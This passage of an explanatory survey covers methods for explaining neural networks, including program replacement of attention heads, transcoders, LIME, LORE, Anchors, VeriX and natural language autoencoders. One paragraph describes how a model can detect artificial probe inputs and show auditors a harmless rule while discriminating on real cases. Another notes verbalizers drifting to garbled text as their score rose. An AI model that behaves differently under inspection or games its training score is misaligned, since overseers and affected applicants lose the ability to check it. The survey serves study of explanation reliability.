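IoU weights all attention equally, although some of it may have no effect on the model's output. Hayes and colleagues therefore also ran the models with programs in place of the heads' own patterns, starting with the heads whose programs fit best.

They measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16% on average, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 11.6.

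Before concluding that the programs do what the heads did, we need to know how much damage other changes would cause. The loan network shows why:

| What replaces the internal unit | Decisions that stay the same |
|---|---|
| "I and L" | 8 of 8 |
| Nothing (its value is always 0) | 7 of 8 |
| "I or L" | 6 of 8 |

The correct program does best, but deleting the unit is almost as good, since that leaves the short rule about guarantors. A test on a small sample of applications could easily fail to distinguish the correct program from no program. The wrong program does more damage than deleting the unit.

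The results for language models follow a similar pattern. When Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with random programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. This is a weak baseline for judging the chosen programs, because a wrong pattern fills later layers with information from the wrong tokens. The chosen programs also beat a harder baseline, deleting the heads, at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the two did similar damage until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

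Hayes and colleagues think that the first heads they replaced were largely "attention sinks", which direct most of their attention to a token where it has little effect. If so, the low perplexity at 25% replacement in TinyLlama shows mainly that these heads hardly matter, and is weak evidence that the programs captured what the heads do.

The same problem affects the results on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover science, common sense and cause and effect. Replacing 30–40% of heads caused no significant loss of accuracy, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture what up to 30–40% of heads do. This seems too strong, because deleting heads worked nearly as well on these benchmarks as replacing them until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Each accuracy also comes from only 200 questions, which gives a standard error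 of about 3.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so a small loss would be hard to see. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because there the programs did better than deletion from the start.

### What the programs leave out

Even with a perfect set of programs, the network would still have to run all the MLPs and compute the values that the attention heads move.

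The programs can also contain learned models of their own. Hayes and colleagues let them call spaCy and NLTK, two libraries for analysing language. A line that makes each verb attend to its subject is easy to read, but spaCy finds the subject with a parser trained on data. The reader understands the instruction without knowing how the parser will apply it to an unusual sentence. (Whether to count such parts when measuring an explanation's length is a separate question.)

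Another limitation is that a program takes only the sentence as input, while a head works with activations that earlier layers have already changed. In *HeadVis*, a study of attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. The tokens alone don't explain why. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head was linking a country to something that didn't belong to it. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", this attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A program could reproduce this from the text only if it encoded the fact that the charity was Zambian and also imitated the earlier head.

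The choice of texts matters too. Luger and colleagues studied a head that researchers already knew helped track line length. On a wider range of text, it also linked the pieces of long words and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". Unexpectedly, it attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Simple stories rarely mention years, so a program fitted to them could easily miss this behaviour. The benchmarks partly check for this problem because they contain quite different text.

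### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took the opposite approach at Anthropic. They left the attention heads in place and replaced the MLPs. Individual units in an MLP, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Their "cross-layer transcoder" computes the features at layer l from the activations xₗ at that layer:

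aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

Here Eₗ is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Features from layer l and all earlier layers then combine to approximate the MLP's output yₗ:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

The D's are also tables of learned weights. Training minimises the difference between ŷₗ and yₗ, plus a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

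These features differ from the attention programs in an important way. With a Python program, the text that people read is also what the computer runs. A feature runs on its numerical weights, and people understand it through a label, such as "say a word beginning with D", which they write after looking at texts that activate it. Ameisen and colleagues report that such labels are often much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active. (Checking descriptions of activations in words is a problem of its own.)

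Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a complete language model that can run on any text. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. A transcoder's errors also change the input to every later layer, where those errors can grow.

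### Error terms

Because half of the answers were different, Ameisen and colleagues built a second version for studying a single prompt, the "local replacement model". They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns, the factors it used to rescale activations, and the output of every MLP. They then held the patterns and factors fixed and added an error term to each reconstruction:

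eₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ

Since ŷₗ + eₗ = yₗ, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

An exact match of this kind is no evidence that the features are right, because any replacement would produce one. Suppose an engineer replaces the bank's internal unit with one that always outputs 0. For the applicant with I=1, L=1, G=0, the real unit outputs 1, so the error term is 1 and the network still approves the loan. If the applicant's income then falls, the error term stays at 1, and the altered network approves an application that the real network rejects.

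A better test is to measure how much the output depends on the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output, and whose arrows show how strongly each node affects the next. The graph's "replacement score" is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features alone. The unit that always outputs 0 would score zero, because the error term contains the whole reason for the approval. One of their example graphs scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for an older design in which each feature affects only its own layer.

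Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, later trained transcoders for a larger open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token across all layers, with the division between layers learned during training. The middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, got more features. This raised the average replacement score over 100 prompts from 0.577, with ten features in every layer, to 0.617. About 38% of the influence on the output still came from error terms.

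Zhuo and colleagues also report a much higher score, 0.902, for completeness. This is the share of a node's direct inputs that are not error terms, averaged over the nodes, so partly explained steps count toward it. Small gaps add up along a path, however. If 10% of the influence at each step came from error terms, only 59% of the influence over a five-step chain would come from the input tokens.

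Error terms have an advantage over a surrogate's unexplained mistakes because they show where the explanation is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request, but they knew which part of the explanation was missing.

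Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves a less visible gap in the explanation. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why a head attended to that word. The head did so because "Sally" followed the previous "Aunt", a rule that would fit in a few lines of Python. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

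### The same output by different steps

Even without error terms, a replacement could compute the right values in the wrong way. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by changing a feature's activation and comparing the effects in the local replacement model with those in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

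*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a tiny network whose workings were known because its weights were set by hand. The network has four yes/no inputs and answers "yes" if exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The transcoder reproduced the network's values on all 16 inputs, but it computed the final answer straight from the inputs and used no features in the second layer. Training encourages such shortcuts because it penalises active features, and a feature that is already active can affect later layers with little extra penalty. Like the two-check account of the loan network, the transcoder's explanation gets every answer right but describes steps that the network doesn't take.

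One replacement for an MLP can also reproduce the MLP's values less accurately than another but preserve the model's output better. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of each MLP's own neurons and trained a simple linear correction to their combined output. This changed the model's predictions less than using transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. They also found that many transcoder features were near copies of single neurons, and that these features accounted for more than half of all feature activity in the late layers of several models.

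### Transformers built to become programs

Some researchers have avoided the problem of imitation by training models that can be converted exactly into code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that its activations consist of separate named variables and each head follows an explicit matching rule. During training, a head can blend several variables or rules, and the blend gradually narrows to a single choice. A converter then turns the trained network into a Python program that computes the same function. These models could sort short lists and label names in text, among other tasks.

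Conversion to code is exact only once the network's choices have been sharpened from blends of options into single options. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examined a model for adding numbers partway through training, when its choices were still blends. The model got 90.5% of answers completely right, while the program they extracted from it got 14.2%.

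Lee and colleagues' best example of what readable code adds is a program that counts how often each value appears in a list. It scored 100% on a sample of test inputs, but a search with a logic solver found that it answered six for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but could not give seven as an answer, because no training example had that answer. Lee and colleagues then ran a similar model on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 mistakes, about one in 8,000, which a random sample could easily miss. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained, five new models answered every input correctly.

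*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a way to connect a readable model to an ordinary one. Researchers trained a model in which most weights are zero, and "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. They could then run part of one model inside the other, and they trained the sparse model to keep the output of these hybrids close to the ordinary model's.

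In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers with no special design. They proved that, if one rescaling step is simple enough, such a model has an exact translation into a programming language for transformers. The translation of a four-layer model that finds the most common character in a text had 16,201,616 lines, which they cut to three by removing everything that made little difference to the output.

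Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the short program matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. Among the tasks for which they had a model that also worked on inputs longer than those in its training, extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 artificial languages. It failed for every model that did not work on longer inputs, possibly because those models rely on many special cases that no short program can reproduce. They think it unlikely that a whole language model could become a simple program, because its training data are so varied. But they suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular tasks, such as the rule that completes "Aunt Sally".

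## How far does an explanation of a single case hold?

Describing part of what a model does is easier than describing all of it, and a rejected applicant mostly wants to know about one decision. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) describe the hope behind local explanations, which is that the boundary between approvals and rejections may be simple near a given case even if it is very complicated overall. But applying the explanation to a second case requires knowing whether that case is close enough, and the main methods differ a lot in how much they reveal about this.

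### A straight line near one case

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") fits a weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model that a program can query. It works as follows:

1. It describes the input x as a list x′ of yes/no components that people can recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches in a photograph.
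2. It makes variations z by removing components at random, and records the model's output f(z) for each.
3. It gives each variation the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). Here D is the distance from the original input, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It picks at most K components and fits a weighted sum g of them to the recorded outputs.

The fitted sum should minimise

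Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where Ω is zero if g uses at most K components and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum is impractical. LIME therefore selects the components with the lasso, a kind of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, and then fits the remaining weights by least squares. With 5,000 variations, explaining a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. A prediction by an image network took about ten minutes.

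The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so we can fit a line with a constant term to all of them instead of sampling. We take D² to be the number of answers on which an input differs from the applicant with I=1, L=1, G=0. Each differing answer then multiplies the input's weight by the same factor, which depends on σ. The last column counts the rows on which the line matches the model, if we treat line scores above 0.5 as approvals.

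| Factor per changed answer | Fitted line | Score for this applicant | Rows right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.25 I + 0.25 L + 0.75 G | 0.50 | 7 of 8 |
| 1/4 | 0.64 I + 0.64 L + 0.36 G − 0.38 | 0.90 | 7 of 8 |
| 1/9 | 0.81 I + 0.81 L + 0.19 G − 0.65 | 0.97 | 5 of 8 |

With equal weights, the only row the line gets wrong is the applicant it was supposed to explain, for whom it gives 0.5 where the model gives 1. It also ranks the guarantor first, although this applicant has none and doesn't need one. With a factor of 1/9, the guarantor comes last and the applicant's score is nearly right, but the line is now wrong for three applicants who have a guarantor. As the factor shrinks further, the line approaches I + L − 1, the same approximation the gradient gave.

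Each of these lines is the best fit for its own weighting, but a customer who sees only the three coefficients can't tell which weighting produced them. LIME's line also returns a number for every possible application, with no indication of where the customer should stop using it.

Ribeiro and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no line that is faithful to it, and they suggest measuring the fit on the variations and showing the result to the user. The choice of components can also rule out a good explanation. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches will reveal that. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process introduces its own uncertainty.

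One local explanation can lead to a discovery about the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers then counted words in the training data and found "Posting" in 22% of the posts, 99% of which were about atheism. LIME's linear fit around a single post could not have supported a conclusion about the whole model alone, but the count made that conclusion credible.

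### A tree with ways out

LORE ("local rule-based explanations"), the method of Guidotti and colleagues, uses a small decision tree instead of a line:

1. It starts with copies of the case and evolves them for ten generations by swapping feature values between copies and changing others at random.
2. Half of the copies evolve towards inputs that resemble the case and get the same decision. The other half evolve towards inputs that resemble it and get the opposite decision.
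3. It fits a decision tree to the resulting neighbours, 1,000 in the main experiments.
4. The path that the case takes through the tree becomes the rule. LORE then looks at the paths that end in the opposite decision, and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the case fails. These are the counterfactual rules.

Suppose the tree for our applicant tests for a guarantor, then income, then debt, and matches the loan model exactly. The rule is "no guarantor, high income and low debt, so approve". The counterfactual rules are "no guarantor and low income, so reject" and "no guarantor, high income and high debt, so reject". Together, the three rules cover all four applicants without a guarantor, and they show that this applicant needs both high income and low debt to be approved. The condition "no guarantor" is unnecessary in the first rule and appears only because the tree tests it first.

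The choice of neighbours matters a great deal. In the first half, LORE gives an input z the score

[f(z) = f(x)] + 1 − d(x, z) − [z = x]

where d is a distance between 0 and 1, and each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The last term keeps out copies of the case itself. For the loan applicant, the best-scoring approved neighbour is the same person with a guarantor. The best rejected neighbours are the same person with low income or with high debt. A guarantor alone separates these three, so a tree fitted only to them would be the short rule "approve if there is a guarantor", which rejects the applicant it is meant to explain. The random changes probably leave enough variety to avoid this extreme outcome, but it is a real risk when there are few features.

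Guidotti and colleagues tested for this kind of failure on data about income, reoffending and German credit applications, with three types of black box. The local tree agreed with the black box about the case being explained 96.2% of the time. Agreement was also high inside the region the rule covers, with an F1 score of 0.959 (1 is perfect).

The counterfactual rules did much worse. LORE can construct the nearest input that satisfies each rule, but the black box gave the predicted opposite decision for only 58.8% of these inputs. A rejected applicant who followed the advice exactly would still be rejected about four times in ten. The researchers also tried four simpler ways of choosing neighbours, and the best of them reached only 50.1%. The tree seems to describe the case's side of the boundary more reliably than it locates the boundary.

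### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME in 2018 with Anchors, which produces a rule and states how reliable it is. An anchor is a set of conditions R that the case satisfies, together with two numbers:

precision(R) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies R)

coverage(R) = P(z satisfies R)

Here z is a random input. For our applicant, the rule "high income and low debt, so approve" has a coverage of 25%, because two of the eight rows satisfy it, and a precision of 1, because the model approves both.

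Anchors builds a rule by adding one condition at a time. As Guidotti and colleagues describe it, the program estimates each candidate's precision from sampled inputs and requires at least 95%. The search for the loan applicant could consider these candidates:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 100% |
| High income | 75% | 50% |
| Low debt | 75% | 50% |
| No guarantor | 25% | 50% |
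| High income, no guarantor | 50% | 25% |
| High income, low debt | 100% | 25% |

A real model has too many candidate rules to sample each one thoroughly. According to *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), Anchors combines a beam search, which keeps several promising partial rules at each step, with a "multi-armed bandit" method. The bandit method uses most of its samples on rules that could still be the best and few on obviously bad ones.

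Unlike LIME's line, the finished rule has a clear boundary, and it returns nothing for the six rows outside that boundary. A customer might still take the rule to mean that the bank rejects anyone without both high income and low debt, which is wrong for three of those six rows. Anchors provides no counterfactual rules to correct this misreading.

A precision of 95% doesn't show which applicants are the exceptions, and they could all belong to one group. Like fidelity, an anchor's precision and coverage depend on who applies, so the same anchor may be less precise at another bank.

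Different runs can also produce different rules for the same case. Guidotti and colleagues ran both methods ten times per case and measured how much the sets of features in the rules overlapped, with 1 meaning identical sets. For one type of model trained on German credit data, the average overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. The differing rules can all be true, because a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. A customer therefore shouldn't assume that a feature missing from the rule is unimportant.

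### Neighbours that do not exist

All three methods run the model on made-up inputs. Many of these are unrealistic, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of work experience or a sentence with half its words missing. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how a model's owner can exploit this to fool LIME and SHAP. The owner trains a detector to recognise unrealistic inputs, and the system applies a discriminatory rule to real applications but a harmless one to inputs that look made up. The explanation then describes the harmless rule, because the system applied it to most of the test inputs.

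One response is to make the variations more realistic, so that they are harder to detect. LORE does this to a small extent by drawing new values from each feature's observed distribution, but it can still combine them in unlikely ways. More realistic variations also make it harder to tell when a surrogate uses the wrong features, because inputs that break the usual correlations are the ones that reveal this.

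Another reply is to check the explanation against the model's decisions on real applications. If the model discriminates, a harmless-looking explanation should fail to match those decisions. But this check requires enough real applicants close to the case, and for detailed data there may be hardly any.

### Rules that a solver has proved

Anchors estimates precision from samples, whereas a logic solver can sometimes prove that a rule has no exceptions. A solver is a program that either finds an input meeting given conditions or proves that none exists. An engineer could ask it for an application with high income and low debt that the bank's network rejects. If none exists, high income and low debt guarantee approval. They are a "sufficient reason" if it is also true that neither guarantees approval alone.

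A simple way to find a sufficient reason is to free the features one by one, using the solver to check each time whether the decision could now change. Suppose an approved applicant has high income, low debt and a guarantor. If the program frees income first and then debt, approval remains certain, so it discards both. Freeing the guarantor as well would allow a rejection, so the guarantor alone is a sufficient reason. If the program starts with the guarantor instead, it discards that and has to keep income and debt. Both reasons are correct and contain no spare features, but the second is twice as long. Finding the shortest reason usually takes too much computation for large inputs, so the length of the reason found depends on the order in which the program frees the features.

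According to Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, earlier solver-based methods handled mainly simple models such as decision trees. The networks they could explain had a single layer of 15 or 20 internal units and distinguished two handwritten digits. These methods also allowed the freed features to take any value, which is often unrealistic for a photograph. VeriX limits the change to a chosen amount ε. It looks for a set A of pixels with this guarantee:

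if x′ equals x on A, and every other pixel changes by at most ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

VeriX starts with the pixels to which the network seems least sensitive, because this tends to produce a smaller explanation. Whenever the solver finds that the decision could change, it also returns an altered image that changes it, so the user gets a counterfactual input for every pixel in the explanation without extra computation.

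The set A looks like a heatmap when drawn over the photograph, but its colours have a definite meaning. For a handwritten 2, A included some of the black background as well as the white stroke, because white pixels in that part of the background could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. A person would expect the stroke to be enough. Anchors and LIME work with whole segments of an image.

For digits, the average explanation contained 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds. For traffic signs, it contained 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. Anchors took 13 seconds for digits and 26 for traffic signs, but its explanations were larger and came without a guarantee. When the researchers pasted the segments that Anchors had chosen onto other images, 85 of 100 digit explanations held across ten new backgrounds, but only 37 held across a thousand. For traffic signs, 72 held across ten and 15 across a thousand.

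That comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, because VeriX's guarantee does not extend to new backgrounds. It covered changes of up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. The explanation also depends on this limit, ε. With ε at 1%, no allowed change could alter the network's answer for one handwritten 0, so every pixel was irrelevant and the explanation was empty.

VeriX+, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced, is faster. It orders pixels by computing how far a change of ε in each could lower the network's score for its answer. It tests batches of pixels together, and it checks the most likely rival answers first. On convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the average results were:

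| Images | VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 106 pixels, 439 seconds | 101 pixels, 42 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 569 pixels, 1,898 seconds | 356 pixels, 251 seconds |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 665 pixels, 1,617 seconds | 554 pixels, 371 seconds |

The photographs have 1,024 pixels each, so the explanation still includes more than half of the image. Wu and colleagues also found that explanations for a simpler digit network averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. The explanations are therefore longer for the decisions an engineer would most like to understand. The researchers have not tested whether people find them useful.

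VeriX is also hard to scale. The basic version runs the solver once per pixel, and each run is an NP-complete problem, a type for which nobody knows an efficient general method. With ε at 3%, one traffic-sign explanation for a convolutional network took about 3.6 hours. A faster analysis, which sometimes fails to reach an answer, took about 2.4 hours on a network with 106,416 internal units, which is still tiny compared with a language model. If the analysis can't decide about a pixel, VeriX keeps that pixel in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation gets longer. In one comparison on digits, it grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

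### What one explanation rules out

The solver's guarantee covers inputs that nobody has tried. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when other local explanations reveal anything about such inputs. They start from what the user already knows about the model, expressed as a class 𝓕 of functions that it might be. Once the user sees the output for a case x₀, the candidates are

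𝓕_predict = {g in 𝓕 : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

and once the user also sees the explanation, they are

𝓕_explain = {g in 𝓕_predict : the explanation is also valid for g at x₀}

The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of n other inputs, there is a positive probability that some pattern of outputs on the sample is possible for 𝓕_predict but impossible for 𝓕_explain. This means the user can rule out some behaviour on other inputs that the output for x₀ had left open.

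For the loan model, 𝓕 could contain all 256 ways to fill in the output column. Knowing that the bank approved our applicant leaves 128. The anchor "high income and low debt, so approve", with a precision of 1, also determines the output for the row with a guarantor, which leaves 64. The anchor is therefore informative. If a sample includes that row, the user knows the decision there without asking the bank.

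Problems arise when features such as income vary continuously and the model may be arbitrarily complicated. Günther and colleagues prove that four kinds of explanation are then uninformative, each for a slightly different reason:

- **Gradients:** A function can change its slope in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ and keep the same outputs on every sampled input. This works for all differentiable functions, and even if there is a limit on how steep they can be.
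- **Counterfactual inputs:** Learning that one other application gets the opposite decision settles that application only. A continuous function or a deep decision tree can still do anything on the rest of the sample.
- **SHAP:** The values depend on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit every sampled input in tiny regions that avoid those inputs, and adjust the average elsewhere.
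- **Anchors with a precision below 1:** If 95% of a region gets approved, a deep tree can place the other 5% wherever it likes. It can therefore produce any decisions on a finite sample and still have exactly the stated precision.

More explanations don't help. The negative results still hold after any finite number of them, provided that the anchors do not overlap.

Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients are reliable for small enough changes still holds. But how small the changes must be depends on the model, and a user who receives only the gradient doesn't know the limit.

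The converse results show that an explanation is informative if the user also knows certain limits on the model. Suppose the loan score rises by 0.1 for each extra £1,000 of income, and the bank guarantees that this slope never changes by more than 0.01 for each further £1,000. The score must then keep rising for the next £10,000. In general, gradients are informative if both their size and their rate of change are limited. SHAP values, anchors and counterfactual inputs are informative for decision trees with a known maximum depth, because a shallow tree has few leaves and some of them are needed to satisfy the explanation.

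Two kinds of explanation are informative even for very complicated models. An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% guarantees the same decision throughout a region. The nearest counterfactual input does too, because every input closer to the case must get the same decision as the case. In practice, programs that search for counterfactuals rarely guarantee that they have found the nearest one, and the precision target in Anchors is 95%. This is a reason to favour methods like VeriX, which prove that a region has no exceptions.

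How worrying this is depends on how much certainty the user wants. The definition counts only behaviour that an explanation excludes for certain, and training may rarely produce the contrived functions used in the proofs. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions for later work and accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging. In the LIME result about "Posting", for example, the researchers used the explanation as a hint and then looked at the data.

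The positive results are also weaker than they sound. An explanation counts as informative if it excludes anything at all, even in a tiny region. For trees of depth K, the proofs use samples of more than 2ᴷ inputs, which is over a billion at depth 30. So a bank that truthfully announces a maximum depth of 30 may tell its customers almost nothing useful. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

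### Small regions are hard to audit

Customers could also pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for contradictions. If the bank tells one applicant "high income and low debt, so approve" and rejects another who meets both conditions, the rule has an exception. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases such an audit needs.

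They treat a local explanation as a region Rₓ around the case and a simple classifier gₓ that applies within it. For an anchor, gₓ is constant, and for LIME it is roughly linear. The explanation's local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which gₓ disagrees with the model. The auditor chooses an acceptable loss γ and tries to estimate how many of the bank's explanations have a higher loss. The auditor sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of applicants, but can't submit new applications.

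Only applicants who fall inside a region can test its explanation. Let λ be the probability that a random applicant falls inside the smallest region. With 1,000 applicants and a coverage of 25%, about 250 people can test a rule. If the coverage is one in a million, there is probably nobody except the person who received it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations for which the audit fails at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

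c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, this is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so regions half the size require about twice as much data. The result holds even when every explanation is as simple as an anchor. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the tolerance on the loss threshold and ε₂ the tolerance on the final estimate, and they leave out logarithmic factors. Since this also grows with 1/λ, the size of the regions really is the main obstacle.

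The regions can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. A straight boundary can separate the answers only within a tiny region. With d features, a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that share is less than one input in a billion.

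The spheres are artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect much the same for photographs. A line fitted around one picture is unlikely to work for any other natural picture. For images, Anchors tests its rules by pasting segments onto other photographs, so most of the inputs that satisfy a rule look like nothing a camera would produce. VeriX has the same limitation in a sharper form. Its guarantee is exact, but hardly any other real photograph will match 181 pixels perfectly and the rest to within 5%. Tables with few features are much easier, and there they consider anchors both useful and possible to audit. (Stating where a rule applies also makes it longer, which matters for the theory of how short an explanation can be.)

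These limits apply to auditors who can only collect cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. Even being allowed to submit applications of their choice would help auditors a lot, at least if they can generate realistic ones that satisfy the rule. If the bank approves 59 random applications of this kind in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 95%, however rare such applicants are. Checking the loan rule takes only two applications, one with a guarantor and one without.

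## Can a decoder's description of internal states be checked?

An auditor can test the loan rule by submitting applications and checking the bank's answers against it. A decoder's description of an activation is harder to test, because an activation in a language model is a list of thousands of numbers and nobody has a set of true descriptions to compare with the decoder's. Anthropic gives this lack of true descriptions as the reason for checking explanations indirectly. A computer predicts something measurable from the decoder's output, and researchers treat accurate predictions as evidence that the output is informative.

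### Predicting one neuron from a sentence

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) was an early large-scale version of this idea, applied to single neurons. The team showed GPT-4 passages marked with the activity of one neuron in GPT-2 and asked for a short description of what activates it. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. The closer the predictions were to the real activity, the higher the description scored.

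The description "high income" predicts that the bank's internal unit is active in four rows of the loan table. The unit is active in two of those four and in no others, so the description has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. "High income, low debt and no guarantor" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. "Income is sufficient for the debt" can't be scored until somebody decides whether a high income is sufficient for a high debt.

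Most of the descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got one that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scores, and even their descriptions did badly, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Interventions on these neurons also gave no evidence that the neurons carry the described concepts to the model's output. OpenAI had warned that the method describes when a neuron is active but not what its activity does.

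The method does have one advantage. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to understand these particular descriptions, so it had to read them as ordinary English.

### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) extended the idea from one neuron to a whole activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only z and returns ĥ, an estimate of h.

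Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and writes down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. The two parts then train together without the summaries. The verbalizer writes explanations of new activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those that lead to a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its original style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild h from whatever the verbalizer wrote.

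The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − 𝔼‖h − ĥ‖² / 𝔼‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require z to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalizers came to write garbled text while their scores rose.

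### Do the explanations mean what they appear to mean?

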